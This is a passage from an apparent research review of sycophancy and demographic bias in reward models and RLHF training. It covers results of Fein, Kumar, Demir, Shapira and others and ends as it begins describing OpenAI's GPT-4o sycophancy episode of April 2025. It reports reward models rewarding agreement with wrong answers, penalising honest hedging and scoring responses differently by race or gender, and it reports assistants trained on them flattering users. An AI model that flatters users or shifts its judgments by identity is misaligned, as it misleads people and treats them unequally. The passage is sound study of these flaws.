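In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested whether five reward models preferred responses that agreed with the user. They used multiple-choice questions with known answers rather than matters of opinion, such as modern art, where nobody can say for certain how much agreement is too much. To the user's message they added the sentence "I think the answer is", followed by one of the options.

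The test included only questions on which the reward model scored the correct answer highest when the user suggested nothing. Agreement with a wrong suggestion therefore means that the suggestion displaced an answer the model had ranked first. The last column of the table is a further calculation, in percentage points.

| Reward model | Agrees with a wrong suggestion | Agrees with a right suggestion | Difference |
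|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% | 72.2 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% | 58.5 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% | 41.3 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% | 40.9 |
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% | −3.1 |

A reward model that followed only merit would favor wrong suggestions 0% of the time and right ones 100% of the time. The four newer models favor right suggestions far more often than wrong ones, so merit affects their scores. The user's opinion affects them too, since an assertion without a reason reversed between 24% and 58% of rankings that had been correct. In those cases, agreeing with the user scores higher than the correct answer, so training pushes the assistant towards agreement.

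DeBERTa, the oldest of the five, agreed with users about equally often whether they were right or wrong. Its weakness at the task partly explains this, so the result isn't evidence of flattery alone. In a separate test on school mathematics, it picked a correct solution over an incorrect one of similar length 49.5% of the time, which is chance. When such a model ranks the right answer first, it is often by luck, and almost any added sentence could change the ranking. Even correct suggestions displaced the right answer in 40% of cases. A control sentence with no suggestion would have shown how much of this was noise, for DeBERTa and for the other models.

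How often a reward model gives way also depends on the subject. Fein and colleagues report this rate separately for four sets of questions, along with how often each model accepted a correct suggestion on questions it had first got wrong. The next table shows the two models that differ most clearly.

| Questions | AllenAI-Llama-8B: gives way when right | AllenAI-Llama-8B: accepts correction when wrong | Skywork-Qwen-8B: gives way when right | Skywork-Qwen-8B: accepts correction when wrong |
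|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 75.6% | 96.3% | 25.2% | 35.3% |
| Academic subjects | 50.0% | 82.6% | 21.9% | 45.2% |
| General knowledge | 26.5% | 70.1% | 19.5% | 36.9% |
| Mixed reasoning tasks | 55.4% | 78.0% | 36.5% | 57.0% |

In every row of the table, Skywork-Qwen-8B gives way to the user less often but also accepts fewer corrections. The frontier assistants that Shapira and colleagues tested showed the same trade-off. On school mathematics, AllenAI-Llama-8B follows the user most of the time, whatever the user suggests, even though a calculation would show whether the user is right.

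A proposed answer to an arithmetic problem is a very small piece of work, and it can be checked against an answer key. To that extent, these results show that reward follows both the merit of the work and the user's view. But a user puts far less of themselves into "I think the answer is C" than into a poem. Whether to agree with that answer is also a question of fact, while a judgment of a poem can be generous without being false.

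### What else honest feedback has to overcome

A reward model might favour praise for weak work without reacting to the user, because honest criticism may need to be longer, more specific and more open about uncertainty than praise. Both papers measured how reward models treat these qualities, but in answers to questions rather than in comments on people's work.

Hedging can lower the score a reward model gives a correct answer. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of correct answers, the reward models' accuracy in ranking them above unhedged wrong answers fell by 22.6 points on average. On multiple-choice mathematics questions, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the hedged correct answer above the unhedged wrong one only 26.5% of the time. If an assistant is honest about the limits of its check and tells a user "I couldn't verify step ten", a reward model of this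 kind may well score that response below one that calls the proof correct.

The penalty for hedging barely depends on whether the doubt is justified. Someone who gives a wrong verdict on a proof should at least say they are unsure, but when the two versions gave the same wrong answer, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the hedged one higher in only 0.7% of cases on the mathematics questions and 10.0% on the mixed reasoning tasks.

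The effect of length depends on the reward model. Fein and colleagues took correct solutions to school mathematics problems, averaging 171 words, and had a language model expand them to an average of 477. AllenAI-Llama-8B preferred the correct solution to a wrong one 81.2% of the time when the correct solution was short, but only 56.2% of the time when it was long. For Skywork-Qwen-8B the rate fell from 84.9% to 71.0%, while for DeBERTa it rose from 49.5% to 83.7%. Fein and colleagues attribute the newer models' penalty for length to training data that developers had curated to remove a preference for long answers. Thorough criticism could therefore lose reward under those models just for being long, but it would gain reward under DeBERTa.

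The four reward models in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* scored vague answers above specific ones about 61% of the time, and their rankings differed from the human majority's on more than half of the pairs. A vague answer mentions many aspects of a topic without giving detail on any of them. The questions were about research on language processing, and the human judges were three of the paper's authors, who knew the field. In feedback on a poem, a vague comment might praise its "rich exploration of memory, loss and identity", while a specific one might say that the last rhyme is forced.

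These preferences add equally to the gap $D$ between praise and criticism for every user, so swapping the user's identity wouldn't detect them. Fein and colleagues found that rewards also depend on how typical a response is of a particular language model's writing. The correlations were weak, around 0.1 on average, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models, so it is better to have the same one write both comments in a test.

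### "I am a woman" before the response

Kumar and colleagues produced the best-known evidence on demographic bias in reward models. They trained their own reward models on public datasets, then placed short statements of identity before the responses. Each model takes a question and two candidate answers as a single input and selects one of the answers.

The first measure, which they call auto-influence, uses two copies of one answer. One copy opens with the prefix $p_1$ and the other with $p_2$. The win-rate deviation is

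$$\omega(p_1,p_2) = \frac{\text{number of answers where the copy with } p_1 \text{ wins}}{\text{number of answers tested}} - 0.5$$

It is 0 if neither prefix has an advantage and 0.5 if the first always wins.

The second measure, cross-influence, uses two different answers, one of which people preferred. Let $\text{acc}(p_1,p_2)$ be the share of pairs in which the reward model picks the better answer when that answer carries $p_1$ and the worse one carries $p_2$. The accuracy deviation is

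$$\alpha(p_1,p_2) = \text{acc}(p_1,p_2) - \text{acc}(\text{none},\text{none})$$

A large negative value means that the prefix on the worse answer often outweighs the difference in quality.

The paper's main example is a reward model built on Llama 2 7B, an open language model from Meta, and trained on a Reddit forum for legal advice, where upvotes stand in for raters' choices. Without prefixes, the model picked the comment with more upvotes 79% of the time. In the table, "woman" stands for the prefix "I am a woman." and the other labels work the same way. The last two columns give the change in accuracy, in percentage points.

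| First prefix against second | Win-rate deviation | Share won by the first | First on the worse answer | First on the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, none | 0.488 | 98.8% | −18.0 | +9.0 |
| Man, none | 0.430 | 93.0% | −3.7 | +1.6 |
| Woman, man | 0.405 | 90.5% | −9.2 | +5.8 |
| Black, none | 0.494 | 99.4% | −15.2 | +8.0 |
| White, none | 0.406 | 90.6% | −4.7 | +0.8 |
| Black, white | 0.294 | 79.4% | −10.2 | +7.2 |

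The reward model nearly always chooses advice that opens with "I am a woman." over an otherwise identical copy without that sentence. Adding the sentence to the worse of two real answers lowers the model's accuracy from 79% to 61%, while adding it to the better one raises accuracy to 88%.

The last two columns show the strength of each preference better than the win rates do. When two answers are identical, even a tiny preference decides the winner, so preferences of different strengths can have similar win rates. "I am a man." beats no prefix 93% of the time but barely changes accuracy when the answers differ in quality. "I am a woman." wins only slightly more often but changes accuracy about five times as much.

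These sentences describe the speaker of the response, not the user. If a user asks for legal advice and the reply begins "I am a woman.", "I" refers to the assistant. An assistant trained on this reward would learn to open its replies with that sentence, not to treat women better. The figures are often cited as evidence that reward models favour or penalise certain users, but we can't conclude that from them.

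The results from Kumar and colleagues provide some evidence of how their reward model treats the author of a piece of writing. Each legal comment is somebody's work, the votes are a rough measure of its merit, and the prefix gives its supposed author an identity. Kumar and colleagues put the prefixes on both better and worse answers, so they varied identity and quality separately, which none of the other demographic tests here did. But their reward model scored the work directly, as a company might if it used one to grade essays. When an assistant gives feedback, the work is in the prompt and the reward model scores the assistant's comment on it.

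The preference seems to come mainly from the training data. Before training on preferences, the underlying language models differed: Flan-T5-Large favoured "white" over "hispanic", while Falcon-7B did the reverse. After training on the Reddit forums, they converged on preferring "woman" over the other gender prefixes and "black" over the other racial ones. Reward models trained on Anthropic's data, where language models had written the responses, mostly preferred no prefix at all. Among the racial prefixes, "white" had a high win rate over "black". Kumar and colleagues suggest that a statement of human identity looks out of place in machine-written text. On Reddit, it could signal that the commenter is about to share relevant experience, which would explain why any prefix beat having no prefix there.

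### A changed word in the prompt

Demir and colleagues put the identity in the prompt. They tested a newer reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, on every pair of requests they had labelled invariant. A language model wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and the reward model scored each response under both versions of the request.

The same response scored 0.243 higher on average when the request described a white person instead of a black one, and 0.236 higher when it described a man instead of a woman. The score was higher under the white prompt in 69.0% of comparisons and under the male prompt in 73.8%. Regardless of direction, swapping race changed the score by 0.508 on average, about twice the net shift, because many of the changes favoured the black prompt.

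The size of the shift depended on which prompt the language model had written the response for. As in the invented example of the professor and the student, the constant preference $c$ is the average of the two shifts, and the own-prompt bonus $b$ is half the difference between them.

| | Race | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| Shift for responses written for the white or male prompt | 0.331 | 0.379 |
| Shift for responses written for the black or female prompt | 0.153 | 0.088 |
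| Constant preference $c$ | 0.242 | 0.234 |
| Own-prompt bonus $b$ | 0.089 | 0.146 |

The constant preference is the larger part, but GRPO cancels it. It also doesn't show that white or male users would get better answers, because scores under different prompts share no common scale. It could still do harm if a developer compared scores across prompts. For instance, if the developer fine-tuned on every response above a fixed score, more of the responses to white and male users would be included.

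The own-prompt bonus can affect GRPO if it varies among the responses to a prompt. If all 16 responses received the same bonus, subtracting the group's average would remove it. But the bonus is evidence that the reward model scores certain content higher when the prompt describes one kind of person. Some responses in a group will contain more of that content and score higher than the rest, so training makes such responses more likely for that kind of person.

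How large is the effect? Take one response written for the white prompt, $y_{\text{white}}$, and one written for the black prompt, $y_{\text{black}}$. Write $\Delta(y)$ for a response's score under the white prompt minus its score under the black one. Subtracting the two shifts and rearranging gives

$$\Delta(y_{\text{white}})-\Delta(y_{\text{black}}) = \big[r(x_{\text{white}},y_{\text{white}})-r(x_{\text{white}},y_{\text{black}})\big]-\big[r(x_{\text{black}},y_{\text{white}})-r(x_{\text{black}},y_{\text{black}})\big]$$

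Each bracket compares two responses under one prompt, so the result doesn't depend on a common scale. The result is $2b$, or 0.178 for race and 0.291 for gender. If the two responses tied under the black prompt, switching to the white prompt would raise the predicted chance that a rater would choose the response written for the white prompt from 50% to about 54%. The corresponding figure for gender is 57%.

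These shifts are small for this reward model. On RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, Fein and colleagues found that it scored good responses 10.7 points above bad ones on average. A shift of 0.2 or 0.3 due to race or gender won't lift a bad response above a good one. It matters when the candidates are nearly equal, which is common in training because one model writes all of them. GRPO also divides by the spread of scores within a group, so a small difference has a large effect when the others are small too.

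A language model, Kimi K2.5, identified the person each request was about and inserted or changed that person's description, so some descriptions are of a patient or another third party rather than the user. About half of the pairs come from health questions and the rest from general requests to assistants. The reward model might react more or less strongly to a user's own identity than it does on average across all pairs.

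### Why the two tests point in opposite directions

Kumar and colleagues' Reddit models scored "woman" above "man" and "black" above "white", but Skywork-Reward-V2 gave higher scores under male and white prompts. The two tests don't measure the same underlying attitude to each group, so these results don't contradict each other.

In one test the woman is the adviser, and in the other she is the person the request is about. Someone could trust advice from women more than advice from men and also write better advice for men. The tests also make different comparisons. Kumar and colleagues compare two responses to one question, so their result is a preference that training can act on. The headline figure from Demir and colleagues compares one response across two prompts, and most of it is the constant part that GRPO cancels. The sign of that constant does not indicate which responses the reward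 model prefers.

The training data probably contribute too. When Kumar and colleagues trained models on Anthropic's machine-written responses instead of Reddit comments, the result on race reversed, and the models scored "white" above "black", as in the Skywork result. The data can't explain everything, however, because the models trained on Anthropic's data still scored "woman" at least as high as "man".

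Neither study separates these explanations. Putting "I am a woman." in the user's message for the Reddit models, and before the response for Skywork-Reward-V2, would show how much the results depend on the sentence's position and how much on the reward model. Until someone tests this, neither result should be treated as a general finding about which groups reward models favour.

### Opinions and dialect

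A reward model may also side with some groups' opinions without any mention of a group. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested seven open reward models on questions from American opinion surveys. For a question $q$, each possible answer $c$ serves as a response, and the rewards become a distribution of opinion:

$$P(c\mid q)=\frac{e^{r(q,c)}}{\sum_{c'}e^{r(q,c')}}$$

Elle then measured how closely this distribution matched the answers of 60 demographic groups.

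How closely a reward model matched a group's opinions depended mostly on the model, but the groups ranked in a fairly consistent order, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 between models. The best matches were with people from the American South and people with less formal education. The method may explain part of this pattern, because a reward model that scores all the options about equally produces an even spread of opinion, which looks most like the most divided groups. Still, if a reward model favours one side of a disputed question, users who argue that side in an essay might receive warmer feedback, and so might the groups they tend to belong to. The survey items contain no essays, so they do not test this.

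Elle also put an identity into the prompt, using a short self-description, an instruction to answer as a member of a group, or a survey question about the trait and its answer. The reward models' opinions hardly moved towards those of the named group, as they should have if the models tailored their preferences to the user. The effect sizes were 0.064 to 0.148, and in most cases the match was better with no identity at all. But adding an identity did make two reward models more likely to reward stereotyped sentences and one less likely.

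This need not conflict with the Skywork result, because any constant that an identity adds to every option cancels in the formula above. Elle's test therefore could not have detected a constant preference like the one Demir and colleagues found. It could have detected changes in the gaps between options, and those were small in both studies. The comparison is loose, since Elle tested older reward models, mostly in 2024, and looked only for movement towards a group's actual opinions, not for movement in any direction.

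A user's dialect can reveal their background even if they never mention it. Kumar and colleagues cite *Rejected Dialects*, a 2025 paper by Mire, Aysola and colleagues, as showing that reward models penalise African American Language. When a user submits a poem in that dialect, the most direct risk is in the assistant's revisions, because the reward model scores them as responses. If it scores a revised stanza lower in the poet's dialect than in standardised English, training pushes the assistant to remove the dialect, even if its comments on the poem are fair. A penalty on responses doesn't show whether the poem's dialect also changes the reward for praising or criticising it.

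### Questions and submitted work

Most of these tests give the reward model a user's question or opinion. Only one clearly includes work a user submitted for comment.

| Test | What the experimenters vary | What the user provides |
|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues, misconceptions | Whether the reply agrees | A false belief |
| Sharma and colleagues, best-of-n | An instruction to set the user's opinion aside | Questions and, in one task, an argument, poem or solution |
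| Bharadwaj and colleagues | How agreeable the reply is | A question that expresses an opinion |
| Fein and colleagues | Whether the suggested answer is right | A question and a suggested answer |
| Kumar and colleagues | The identity of the response's speaker | A question or request |
| Demir and colleagues | Race or gender in the request | A general request, often about health |
| Elle | The answer option and a stated identity | A survey question |

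The best-of-n test varied the instruction to the reward model and measured how closely the selected comments followed the user's attitude to the work. It didn't compare good work with bad, so it doesn't show whether the reward model would have favoured praise more for a good poem than for a weak one.

The demographic results are harder to apply to submitted work than the results on agreement. A user who writes "I think the answer is C" and a user who submits a wrong solution both make a claim that the assistant can check, so a reward model that rewards agreeing with the first may well reward approving the second. A health question has no such similarity to a submitted poem. The own-prompt bonus shows that Skywork-Reward-V2 prefers somewhat different content for different people, but that content could differ in its examples, tone or amount of detail. The bonus doesn't necessarily mean that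 the reward model scores praise any higher.

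## What training does with the bias

Most biases researchers have measured in raters and reward models are small. Raters prefer the more agreeable of two responses only somewhat more than half the time, and the own-prompt bonus in Skywork-Reward-V2 moves a rater's predicted choice by a few percentage points. But training repeatedly raises the probability of whatever scores higher, so a slight preference can turn into something the assistant does nearly every time.

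### How a small gap grows

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how this happens. They start from the usual aim of RLHF, which is to earn as much reward as possible without moving too far from the starting model. If training achieves that aim exactly, the new probability of a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

$$\pi_\beta(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z(x)}$$

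Here $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the starting model and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The parameter $\beta$ sets the strength of the optimisation, and a higher $\beta$ means a weaker penalty for moving away from the starting model. The reward is in an exponent, so equal increases in reward multiply a response's probability by equal factors.

Suppose every response either praises a poem or criticises it, and the starting model praises it with probability $p$. Rearranging the paper's result gives the odds of praise after training:

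$$\frac{p_\beta}{1-p_\beta} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{m_1}{m_0}$$

Here $m_1$ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over the starting model's praising responses, and $m_0$ is the same average over its critical ones. Praise becomes more common exactly when $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$, meaning that praise is over-represented among high-reward responses.

In the earlier worked example, praise of the weak poem scored 0.5 higher than criticism when the user was a professor and 0.5 lower when the user was a student. If all replies that praise the poem get the same score, and all replies that criticize it get the same score, $m_1/m_0$ is $e^{\beta D}$. The table gives the share of replies that praise the weak poem.

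| Strength $\beta$ | Professor, starting at 50% | Student, starting at 50% | Professor, starting at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 38% | 3% |
| 4 | 88% | 12% | 13% |
| 10 | 99% | 1% | 75% |

With $\beta$ at 1 and a starting share of 50%, the assistant praises the professor's poem exactly as often as the reward model predicts raters would choose the praise. Stronger optimisation amplifies that predicted preference. At a $\beta$ of 10, a 62% preference for praise leads the assistant to praise the professor's poem 99% of the time, and the professor and the student get opposite verdicts on the same twelve lines.

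The last column shows that one of the paper's claims holds only for weak optimisation. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia conclude that a confident starting model is practically immune, because the change in the rate of praise is proportional to $p(1-p)$. With weak optimisation, praise rises only from 2% to 3%, but with strong optimisation the same gap raises it to 75%, because the exponential factor outweighs the low starting rate. Only a starting model that never praises the poem is unaffected, since the formula can't add responses that the model would never write.

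Some compliments score higher than others. With weak optimisation only the average rewards matter, but strong optimisation depends more on the highest scores. Suppose a model praises half the time and every criticism scores 1. Nine compliments in ten score 0, and the tenth, an unusually eloquent one, scores 4. The average compliment then scores 0.4, well below the score for criticism. With best-of-n selection, the chosen response is a compliment only 23% of the time when n is 4, but 56% of the time when n is 16 and 96% when n is 64. A developer who compared average rewards, or tried only a small n, would conclude that this reward model discourages flattery.

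### The bias in the raters

Optimisation can enlarge a gap in reward but can't create one, so the gap has to come from the preference data. The pairs that matter are those in which one response agrees with the user's false belief and the other corrects it. A comparison of two agreeing responses says nothing about whether agreement beats correction. For these mixed pairs, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* defines a measure of rater bias:

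$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{P(y_1\succ y_0\mid x)}{1-P(y_1\succ y_0\mid x)}\right]$$

where $y_1$ agrees, $y_0$ corrects, and $P$ is the share of raters who prefer the first to the second. If the raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry formula and the data are unlimited, $B$ equals the average reward of agreeing responses minus the average reward of correcting ones. Weak optimisation then makes the assistant more sycophantic on that prompt exactly when $B$ is positive.

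Because $B$ averages log-odds rather than win rates, one decisive loss can outweigh many narrow wins. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the agreeing response in each of nine pairs, but only 1% prefer it in a tenth, where the flattery is absurd. Agreement wins 54% of the votes overall, yet $B$ is −0.09 and the learned reward slightly favours correction.

A balanced dataset does not protect against the bias either. If raters favour whichever side the user takes, $B$ can be positive both for users who believe a claim and for users who deny it. Training on equal numbers of each then teaches the reward model to favour responses that agree with the user, whatever the user believes.

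Real choices never fit the formula perfectly, and the paper also gives a guarantee for that case. If the raters' probabilities and the model's predictions for mixed pairs all lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$, and the predictions are off by $\varepsilon$ on average, then the gap in average reward is at least

$$B(x) - \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta(1-\delta)}$$

With probabilities between 10% and 90% and an average error of two percentage points, $B$ has to exceed 0.22 to guarantee the direction of the drift. This corresponds to a uniform preference for agreement of about 55.5%. The strongest feature in Sharma and colleagues' regression on HH-RLHF raised a response's chance of winning to about 56%, or a $B$ of 0.24, so a bias of roughly the measured size would be just enough. The comparison is rough because the regression covered all kinds of prompts, not just those with false beliefs. A smaller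 bias could have the same effect, but this wouldn't be guaranteed.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia conjecture that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the responses, because a rater who holds the misconception in the prompt will like hearing it confirmed. Comparing Chatbot Arena's real users with HH-RLHF's crowdworkers gave this conjecture mixed support at best.

They did test whether agreement earns higher rewards in practice. They added either a hesitant wrong suggestion from the user or a challenge to the model's first answer to factual questions from Sharma and colleagues' test set. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 responses that endorsed the error and 64 that corrected it, and public reward models scored them all. The corrections had the higher average score on most prompts, but the endorsements did on roughly 30–40%.

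They then used best-of-n selection on responses from an ordinary instruction-tuned model. On prompts where endorsements had scored higher, a larger n produced more sycophancy, and on the others it produced less. They used the reward scores both to group the prompts and to select the responses, so some match was to be expected. But they had measured the gap in scores on responses that one model was instructed to write, and it still predicted what happened to responses that another model wrote without those instructions. The same bias can therefore make an assistant more sycophantic on some questions and less on others, and an average over all questions would hide both effects.

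The same algebra applies if "praises weak work" replaces "agrees with a false belief". But the 30–40% figure doesn't apply to praise, because it comes from factual questions, and a reward model can judge more reliably whether an answer names the wrong capital city than whether a dull poem deserves a compliment.

### A training run that widened demographic differences

Demir and colleagues directly tested how training affects identity bias. To start with as little demographic bias as possible, they fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, on 10,000 prompts from conversations with no references to people. They then trained it with ordinary GRPO for 1,000 steps on their invariant pairs, where only race or gender differs and both users should get the same response. Skywork-Reward-V2 scored 16 responses to each prompt, but the procedure never compared responses across the two halves of a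 pair.

Reward rose, even on held-out prompts that mention no demographic group. Three of the four tests for demographic differences got worse.

| Test | What it measures | After ordinary GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| DiscrimEval | Difference between groups in the log-odds of a "yes", over 70 decisions such as whether to approve a loan | Wider gap |
| Difference Awareness | Accuracy on 698 multiple-choice questions where both groups should get equal treatment | Lower accuracy |
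| Judge scores | Marks from three LLM judges for consistent substance, assumed capability and tone, and for not remarking on race or gender unasked | Lower on all four |
| BBQ | Accuracy and stereotyped answers on multiple-choice questions about black and white women and men | Better on both |

A developer who had run only BBQ would have concluded that training had made the model fairer. BBQ is multiple choice, whereas the judges read free text and found different advice for the two groups, stereotypes, changes of tone, and claims presented as citations. A single response often had several of these problems.

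Demir and colleagues also checked whether the reward model rewarded the differences. They took the responses written for one group, swapped the demographic words, and compared their scores with the scores of responses written for the other group, all under the same prompt. Before training, the two sets scored almost the same. Afterwards, each group's own responses scored higher under its own prompt. The model had learned to write differently for different people in ways that earned higher scores from the reward model, as expected from the own-prompt bonus.

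It is less clear how much of this would happen in an ordinary training run. Demir and colleagues describe their starting model as invariant but unhelpful. A model that says little has few chances to say different things to different people, so some of the widening may have come from the model saying more. Every prompt in the run also named a race or a gender, which few real requests do. The penalty for moving away from the starting model was only 0.001, roughly a $\beta$ of 1,000 on GRPO's standardised rewards, so the drift probably depended more on when they stopped training than on the penalty.

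A second run partly addresses the objection about the prompts. It mixed the invariant pairs with requests whose answers should depend on race or gender and with requests that mention neither. The DiscrimEval gap still grew under ordinary GRPO. Accuracy still fell on the equal-treatment questions, but it rose on the questions that call for different treatment. Both accuracy changes would follow if the model had become more likely to treat groups differently without getting better at recognising when it should.

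The judge scores deserve some caution too. Each judge saw one response at a time and had to imagine how it would read with the race or gender swapped. On responses from the starting model, the three judges gave identical marks 81% of the time, but their agreement beyond chance was low (average weighted kappa 0.26) because nearly all the marks were close to the maximum. Averages over many pairs are steadier than individual marks, though, and scores on DiscrimEval and Difference Awareness, which don't use judges, also got worse.

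*First-person fairness in chatbots* (2025), by Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI, measures bias differently. As Demir and colleagues describe it, a language model compares responses and applies the same test to every task, which is whether the difference reflects a harmful stereotype. During the same training, the rate of harmful stereotypes can fall while the difference in treatment that Demir and colleagues measure grows. For example, an assistant might stop steering women away from engineering but start giving them gentler, less technical answers about their savings. Evidence that post-training reduces harmful stereotypes therefore wouldn't contradict the GRPO result, and a developer who wants equal feedback for equal work would need to measure both.

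None of the training or test prompts in the GRPO experiment was built around work submitted for comment. If a model's tone or advice differs between two users, its feedback on their poems might differ too, but the difference could be limited to the suggestions and examples, with the verdict unchanged.

### Judges with supportive instructions

An LLM judge's instructions can bias it even if no human rater shares that bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this with values that sound harmless, such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. They started with about 3,600 values that a study had catalogued in real conversations between people and AI systems, and picked 20 because they were likely to make a judge favour sycophantic responses. Claude Opus then wrote two grading rubrics for each value, one stressing the value and one stressing its opposite. The request to Claude didn't mention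 sycophancy.

Some of the judge's rubrics rewarded deference to the user. The supportiveness rubric rewarded responses that validate the user's views and penalised those that challenge the user's position. The social harmony rubric rewarded avoiding contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong".

Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO under each of the 40 rubrics, for 1,000 steps on prompts from Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF. They tested each model on about 3,300 messages written to draw out unwarranted agreement. A separate grader judged the replies and was given how valid each claim was, but not the rubric.

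| Judge's rubric | Inappropriate agreement after training |
|---|---|
| Stresses the value | 39.88% |
| Neutral | 37.89% |
| Stresses the opposite | 36.93% |

The difference between the paired rubrics was 2.95 points after 1,000 steps. It was positive for all 20 values and largest for supportiveness, at 5.98 points. It grew from 0.34 points after 10 steps to 1.07 after 250 and 1.66 after 500, and showed no sign of levelling off by step 1,000. The amplification argument predicts this pattern.

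The effect is still small for such blunt instructions. A judge told to reward avoiding factual corrections moved the model by 3.97 points relative to a judge told to do the opposite. Part of that difference comes from the opposite rubrics, which made the model less agreeable than the neutral judge did. Under the neutral judge, the model already agreed inappropriately in more than a third of cases, so most of the behaviour didn't come from the choice of value.

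The choice of values also matters, because when Bhattacharjee and colleagues tried 20 values chosen at random, the differences went in both directions. They present the experiment as proof that the mechanism can operate, not as an estimate of how often developers trigger it by accident. The figures above pool test messages on five subjects, only one of which is the user's own work, so the effect on feedback about that work could be larger or smaller than 2.95 points.

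### What was there before preference training

If approval is the main cause of sycophancy, a model should become much more sycophantic when it first trains on preferences. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, looked for that jump and mostly didn't find it. They used SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, three small model families whose developers have released a copy of the model after every training stage. The table gives sycophancy scores in percent after pretraining, after supervised fine-tuning, after preference training, and at release.

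| Benchmark and model | Pretrained | Fine-tuned | Preference-trained | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval, SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval, OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval, Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions, SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinions, OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinions, Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
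| ELEPHANT, SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT, OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT, Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

In every row, the fine-tuned model already scored at least 92% as high as the preference-trained model. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine rows, by 4.2 points on average, and lowered it or left it unchanged in the other five. The largest single rise after fine-tuning, 11.7 points for OLMo 3 on opinions, came in the last stage, which uses verifiable rewards.

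The three benchmarks measure different things. SycEval, which Gupta and colleagues audited, measures how often a model abandons a correct answer to a mathematics or medical question when the user objects. In the opinion test, from earlier work by Perez and colleagues, a user gives a short biography and some core beliefs, then asks the model to choose between two positions. The score is how often the model sides with the user. The ELEPHANT score averages four rates: how often the model validates the user's feelings in each of two kinds of advice, how often it gives indirect advice, and how often it accepts the user's framing.

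A share such as 92% overstates fine-tuning's role, because a model that ignored the user would still side with the user about half the time on the opinion test. Counting only the excess over 50%, Tülu 3 after fine-tuning had 83% of the excess it had after preference training, and OLMo 3 had 68% of its final excess. For Tülu 3, preference training accounted for 7.2 of the 19.9 points gained since pretraining. That contribution is secondary, as Yang and colleagues say, but not negligible. SmolLM3 was already at 91.8% and had little room to rise.

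In the ELEPHANT rows, most of the jump at fine-tuning is in validation and indirectness. Acceptance of the user's framing was already high in the pretrained models and stayed fairly level. Part of the jump may come from the model learning the manner of an assistant, since before fine-tuning it only continues text. Neither fine-tuning nor preferences seems to be the main source of framing acceptance, the behaviour closest to a verdict.

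Yang and colleagues also searched the training data for the source of the behaviour. They recorded each model's internal activity as it gave agreeing and disagreeing answers to 450 opinion questions, and took the average difference as a "sycophancy direction". Pushing the activity along this direction made SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 clearly more sycophantic in open-ended replies but barely affected OLMo 3. They then measured how strongly each training dataset activated the direction. Fine-tuning and preference data scored about the same per example, but the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples as preference examples, and the four highest-scoring datasets in each model family were all fine-tuning datasets.

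The amount of data may be a poor guide to its effect on the model. Supervised fine-tuning imitates the responses it is given, whereas preference training learns from the difference between the chosen and rejected responses. A small dataset with a consistent difference can therefore change the model more per example than a large one without it. In all three families, the chosen responses scored higher on the sycophancy direction than the rejected ones. That direction may also measure more than sycophancy, since the high-scoring examples tend to involve invented personas and cheerful words such as "glad" and "pleased".

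The results are also consistent with raters' approval influencing the models before the preference stage. Larger commercial models that had already been through preference training wrote much of the fine-tuning data. A small model that imitates them could pick up habits that their raters rewarded. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't trace this influence, because the larger models' training recipes aren't public.

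These findings also don't refute the amplification argument. It implies that the bias grows only where the reward favours agreement and declines elsewhere, so four rises and five falls or standstills are compatible with it. At the preference stage, all three model families were trained directly on pairs of responses, using direct preference optimisation or a related method. None was trained using a separate reward model to score thousands of fresh responses, where searching for unusually high scores would do the most damage.

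The study leaves most questions about feedback on a user's work unanswered. None of its benchmarks has the user submit an essay, a proof or a poem for comment, and none compares good work with weak work. It does weaken the assumption that an unbiased reward model would produce an unbiased assistant, because a model may already tend to agree with users before preference training.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

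OpenAI has published an unusually detailed account of a deployed assistant that became too flattering. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. By Sunday 27 April the company had noticed a problem, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback, which had made responses "overly supportive but disingenuous".

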